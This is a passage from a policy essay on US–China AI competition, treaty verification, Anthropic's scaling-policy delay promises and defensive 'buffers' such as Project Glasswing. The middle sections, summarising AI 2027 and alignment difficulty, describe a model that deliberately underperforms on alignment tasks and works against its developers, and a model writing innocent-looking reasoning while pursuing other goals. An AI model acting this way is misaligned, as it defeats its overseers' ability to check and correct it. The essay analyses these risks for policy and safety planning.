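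The laboratory would have to stay ahead of everyone else, or each government would suspect the other of racing in secret. If it stayed ahead, Goldstein and Salib think inspectors could pay less attention to weaker models elsewhere. Their precedent is New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. They acknowledge that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and conclude that Washington and Beijing should also reduce tensions over Taiwan. A sceptic could reply that inspections tend to fail when governments need them most.

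A larger difficulty is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are ahead now, so the joint laboratory could lead only if the United States made them hand over their best work or hold back. Goldstein and Salib do not say how it would do that. Even without a rival, the joint laboratory would not necessarily be safe. The main reason to hurry would be gone, but its two owners would still have to decide to slow down.

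Katzke and Futerman suggest a narrower treaty that bans only projects to build superintelligence. They draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because the inspections needed to prove compliance would also expose other military secrets. This problem is smallest when the banned technology looks different from civilian technology and isn't used throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. A project to build superintelligence might meet both, because it would need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and because nobody would yet depend on the result.

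Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, so inspectors would need other methods. Katzke and Futerman mention whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest cameras that reveal tampering, like those used in nuclear inspections, and chips that report which country they are in. They also suggest an idea they call speculative, in which AI inspectors would read a laboratory's code and report only whether the laboratory was obeying the rules, so that no human inspector learned its secrets.

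DeepSeek's success with a small cluster makes a treaty look harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman had warned in a footnote that better algorithms might shrink the projects that inspectors need to find. Goldstein and Salib reply that if DeepSeek could match o1 with few chips, it could do far better with many, so the strongest models will still come from large, conspicuous sites. That is a good answer if the treaty is meant to stop either side from getting ahead, but a poor one if it is meant to prevent a dangerous capability, because a system can be dangerous without being the strongest.

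If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, as Amodei guessed, a system that needs 100,000 chips when two governments sign a treaty will need about 6,000 after two years and 1,600 after three. A fixed limit on chips would soon be useless, so inspectors would have to lower it every year, until it covered clusters that many ordinary companies own. Verification is therefore much more promising for a pause of a year or two than for a permanent ban or the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires.

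Someone would also have to enforce the treaty, and Amodei has objected that the means to do so are lacking. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood the dangers, the prospect of a race would be enough to deter them from breaking it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force, and would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Amodei's objection is therefore stronger against Katzke and Futerman, but enforcement by sabotage could start a war.

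Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a more modest agreement, a ban on publishing the weights of models with an expert virologist's skills. Neither government wants terrorists to have such a model, and compliance would be easy to check because anyone can see published weights. The ban would not slow a race between the two countries, but it would deal with the danger from published weights, which no American lead can remove.

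### What the two governments had agreed by late 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), in China Daily, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language that reveals little. A few days later, Xi Jinping came to Washington for a three-day summit with Trump. According to the Chinese account of their talks, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse.

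The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, not a negotiation about whether to build a system far beyond human ability.

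The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

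An incident channel could be useful in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. If a Chinese data centre failed during a tense period, officials in Beijing might suspect American sabotage, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Either country could also use the channel to warn the other about a model that had escaped its developer's control. But the September announcements set no limit on what either country may build, created no inspections, and gave neither side a reason to believe that the other would match a slowdown.

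ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) also noted that the two leaders described the danger differently. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint requires both governments to think that racing alone would be nearly as bad as racing together. Trump has little reason to think so if he doubts the danger, and Xi's statement doesn't show that he would give up a chance to win.

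Washington continued to compete while it talked. Its new rule on rented chips took effect eight days after Bessent announced the dialogue. A government can restrict a rival's access to chips and still negotiate with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during their arms race. So far, though, the chip rule is legally binding and has a deadline, while the dialogue commits the two governments only to exchanging views.

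## How long a lead would have to be, and whether it would be used

Without an agreement that slows both countries down, extra time for safety has to come out of the American lead. The leader can either slow its own development, so that researchers have longer to learn how to control the systems they are building, or keep developing but withhold a new model from the public, so that likely targets of an attack can prepare before attackers have anything similar.

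Slowing down is meant to reduce the risk that developers lose control of their own systems, and it uses up the lead month by month. Keeping a model private guards against misuse. The company loses revenue but little or none of its lead, because it can keep working on the next model.

### How "AI 2027" spends two months

The most detailed account of a leader slowing down is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story published in April 2025, less than three months after R1. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, as it automates AI research. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind by September 2027, helped by the theft of one model's weights.

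That month OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but managers hesitate because a pause could give China the lead. In October someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of managers and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

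OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and trains a more transparent replacement, Safer-1. The switch takes time, and it also slows OpenBrain's research, because Agent-4 made AI research 70 times faster and Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster. By December the two countries' systems are about equally capable, and OpenBrain doesn't get its first aligned model, Safer-2, until January 2028.

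OpenBrain recovers because it has more chips. In November the president uses emergency powers to close the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of brilliant researchers making up for a shortage of chips. In their story that is no longer possible, because AI systems do the research on both sides. By February OpenBrain is ahead again.

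The story therefore gives limited support to the idea of a lead as a safety margin. Two months are not enough for the alignment work, and a large compute advantage makes up for the shortfall. The slowdown also does not make the Chinese system safer. DeepCent's managers suspect that their model has the same fault as Agent-4, but they think they can't slow down, so they choose a quick fix that doesn't work.

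Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend this course. They first wrote an ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing, which they found more plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The hopeful ending depends on researchers catching the model in time, a divided committee voting for caution, and alignment taking about three months.

Three months is more time than it sounds when research is moving this fast. Just before the vote in AI 2027, OpenBrain is making a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so its two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace. If safety research speeds up as much as other research, even a short lead in a fast takeoff could allow a lot of it. But AI systems would be doing most of that research, and the reason for slowing down is that nobody is sure those systems can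 be trusted.

### Whether a few months would be enough

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests plans for four levels of political will, each with a different amount of time available. Plan A needs a strong international agreement, which might allow a slowdown of ten years or so. Plan B needs an American government that treats a longer lead as a top security priority, which might give developers one to three years. In Plan C the government does little, but the leading company is two to nine months ahead of less careful rivals and is willing to use much of that lead for safety. In Plan D the leading company isn't willing to do so, and a small group of worried employees does what it can.

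The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would fit Plan B. The leads of three to eight months that testers have measured since R1 fit Plan C, at least if the leading company's rivals are all Chinese. Anyone who thought in 2024 that the United States was two years ahead, and changed the estimate to six months after R1, had moved from Plan B to Plan C.

How much that matters depends on how hard alignment is. *AI 2027* describes a fairly easy case. Safer-1 has to reason in English, unlike Agent-4, which reasons in long strings of numbers that people can't read. So researchers can change Safer-1's training, read its reasoning to see which goals it has learned, and try again. When failures are visible, they can make many attempts in a few months.

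In a harder case, a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while working towards something else. A failed attempt would then look like a success, and repeating it would teach researchers nothing. They would first need a reliable way to tell the difference, which might take years to invent. A six-month delay could use up the lead without reducing the uncertainty.

Suppose researchers have the same chance each month of finding a method that works, and would need *T* months on average. If a lead gives them *t* extra months, their chance of finding it in that time is 1 − e^(−t/T).

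| Extra time | Easy: 3 months on average | Moderate: 18 months | Hard: 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 49% | 11% | 3% |
| 6 months | 86% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 years | almost 100% | 74% | 33% |
| 10 years | 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

If alignment is easy, six months of available time is nearly as good as two years. If it is moderately hard, cutting the time from two years to six months lowers the chance of success from 74 to 28 per cent. If it is hard, even two years would probably not be enough, and only something like Greenblatt's Plan A offers good odds.

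The numbers are invented, and assuming a constant monthly chance is optimistic if the early months go to work that leads nowhere. But they show why two people can agree that the lead is six months and still disagree about whether it is worth having.

### A national lead is not a company lead

A company that slows down has to worry about its nearest rival, whichever country that rival is in. In *AI 2027*, the nearest rival is Chinese because China has stolen the leading company's model weights, and the other American companies are three to nine months behind. In 2026 the nearest rivals were American. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Anthropic released Fable 5. Release dates are a rough guide to ability, but a month is much less than most estimates of the gap between the United States and China.

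Suppose American company A is two months ahead of American company B and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. Company A considers a four-month pause. The developers that don't pause keep their old pace, even after they catch up.

| Who pauses for four months | Frontier stands still for | In front afterwards | American lead over China afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | no time | A | 6 months |
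| Only A | 2 months | B | 4 months |
| Both American companies | 4 months | A | 2 months |

If A pauses alone for four months, the frontier stops for only two, because B then catches up and moves on. A can't delay the frontier by more than its lead over its nearest rival, however long it waits. Pausing alone also puts B in first place, and B may be less careful. If both American companies pause, the frontier stops for the full four months and the United States is still ahead of China.

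A large national advantage in chips doesn't solve this problem, because no single company owns all the chips. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, explains why the group, which also produced *AI 2027*, puts China only three to six months behind even though the United States has five times as much compute. It estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If China gathered 10 per cent into one national project, Google would have only one and a half times as much compute as its largest Chinese rival, rather than 15 times as much.

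Pooling American chips would restore the advantage, as it does in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story. But it takes an extraordinary use of government power and leaves one project under the control of a small group of executives and officials, some of whom, in the story, fantasise about taking over the world. A law that slowed every American developer equally would avoid concentrating control in this way, as long as Chinese developers were far enough behind.

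### When Anthropic promises to delay

In January 2026 Amodei described a lead as a "buffer" that democracies could use to be cautious. On 24 February his company, Anthropic, set out when it would use its own lead this way in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The new version replaced a much simpler promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That promise did not depend on what competitors did.

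Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change inside the company, expected it to upset some people. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but that the company was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

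The new promises are in an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay until it can |
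| A competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first row shows a company policy based on the argument that a lead provides a safety margin. Anthropic promises to use up its lead until what remains is no longer significant, but it doesn't say how many months count as "significant" or "soon". If it had a five-month lead and considered anything under three months insignificant, it would have two months for safety work under this promise.

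Enterprise AI World reported that Anthropic would delay if its leaders thought it was ahead and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The text of Anthropic's commitment is stricter about risk, because it requires a delay unless Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It is looser about the lead, because it requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else, including other American companies, will reach the same level soon.

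The promises to delay also apply only to very advanced models. In February, Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a more detailed test, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The promise therefore covers roughly the start of the takeoff that Aschenbrenner worried about, and little before it.

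A single fast follower with weak safeguards can release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay. The first applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead, which it loses if a competitor is close behind. The second applies only if all its competitors have shown that their models are safe. Several Chinese companies were within eight months of the frontier in 2026, and most leading Chinese companies had published no safety test results by 2025. Whether eight months is close enough to release Anthropic from the first promise depends on how it interprets "soon".

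When neither promise applies, Anthropic is mainly required to explain its decision. If it thinks the industry is imposing high risk and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of the benefits of continuing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Since April, Anthropic has also stated in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This is a weaker commitment than the one in the original policy, because Anthropic could still decide not to pause.

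Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that stops alone could make the world less safe, because the most careless developers would then set the pace. In the example of companies A and B, A's stopping would make the world less safe if B was much more careless and two months of extra time were worth little, but not if those two months were enough to fix a dangerous fault that B would also have had, and A shared the solution. The policy's general reasoning isn't enough to determine which case is more likely, because that depends on how hard alignment is.

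### Time to prepare defences

A leader that won't slow down can still give others a warning. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET and former OpenAI board member, calls the time this provides an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) replies to Hendrycks and colleagues, who wanted to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands indefinitely. She thinks that is impossible without very intrusive surveillance, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls so quickly. The first model to reach a given level needs a world-class data centre, but often only a couple of years later an equally able one runs on a good gaming computer.

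The buffer is the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it is widely available. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare. Toner suggests preparing for hacking by helping the operators of power grids and other vital services improve their security, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biological weapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and working on vaccines that protect against many strains. She offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in either field.

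People can lengthen the buffer at both ends. Better tests can reveal a dangerous ability earlier, perhaps before any model fully has it. If tests detect the ability three months before the first closed model fully has it, and an open model matches that model six months later, defenders have nine months. Developers can also delay wide access to the ability, and Toner supports modest efforts to do so. She values the existing custom of keeping the most advanced models closed while open equivalents arrive months or years later.

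R1 showed how short that delay could be. An open model with similar skill in mathematics and programming followed o1 by four months. OpenAI could withdraw a customer's access to o1 if it noticed misuse, but it had no such control over R1. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train away any safeguards it has. Anthropic cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did.

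Whether followers copy or invent matters a great deal for a pause but hardly matters here, because a company that could never overtake the leader still ends the buffer if it copies a dangerous ability and publishes the weights. The company's nationality doesn't matter either. An American developer that published its best model would end the buffer at once, even if the US still led China by six months.

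The buffer against criminals and terrorists can also lengthen without the American lead growing. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models to themselves, which would have this effect. It would not protect against the Chinese state, which could use those models whether or not their weights were public.

Pausing development would delay the next dangerous ability, but it wouldn't give defenders more time to deal with one that already exists, because followers would keep working towards it. If a new one appeared every three months and open models were six months behind, defenders would always be preparing for two at once. Toner thinks her approach might fail if several new threats arrived together like this.

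She also limits it to misuse. She argues that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Six months is enough time to repair some software, but it doesn't protect against a system that escapes its developer's control on the first day.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a buffer of this kind in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws without human help and combine several into one attack. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

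In the clearest published result, Anthropic reported in May that developers of the Firefox web browser, with access to the model, had fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in the previous month as in an average month of 2025. At the 2025 rate, those fixes would have taken until late 2027.

This is good evidence that a few months of early access can be useful, but Firefox is a favourable case. It has a professional security team, and its users get repairs through automatic updates. A hospital or water company may run old software that nobody maintains, and a model that finds flaws quickly is little help there until somebody repairs them. The number of bugs fixed also doesn't show how many dangerous ones remain.

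How long the window lasted depends on when a comparable model became available to everyone. It was probably still open in the summer, when GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both scored below the leading American models in government cybersecurity tests. The lag of six to seven months measured in October suggests that the best open model was then about as good as the closed models of March or April. If so, the window lasted about half a year and closed around October or November 2026. This estimate is based on the general lag, and a direct comparison between an open model and Mythos Preview could give a different date.

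Six months would have been enough time to make many repairs to Firefox, but it is very little time for the larger projects on Toner's list, such as rebuilding the security of a country's power grid, unless they had started before the model existed.

Mythos Preview also shows how hard it is to separate safety from power. Partners used the model to repair software, but it can use the same skill to break into software. Anthropic wrote that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into vital American systems. It also quoted a Chinese security analyst who compared the model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" in the hands of the other side. American companies saw the programme as defensive, but he saw it as a new weapon, which would give a rival government a reason to speed up.

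### What developers had done with their leads by late 2026

Project Glasswing is a documented case of a leading developer using its lead to prepare defences. The project restricted access, but Anthropic kept releasing new models, including Fable 5 in June, two months after Mythos Preview.

In the July edition of its policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". Two months later, Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities.

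None of this shows what a company would do with a long lead. Anthropic's main promise to delay applies only if the company has a model that can transform AI research and no competitor is close to building one. That promise has been hard to test because American companies have been releasing rival models a month apart, with Chinese companies a few months behind them. With a two-year lead, a company might be willing to wait, as Aschenbrenner hoped, or it might decide that it had time to deal with problems later.
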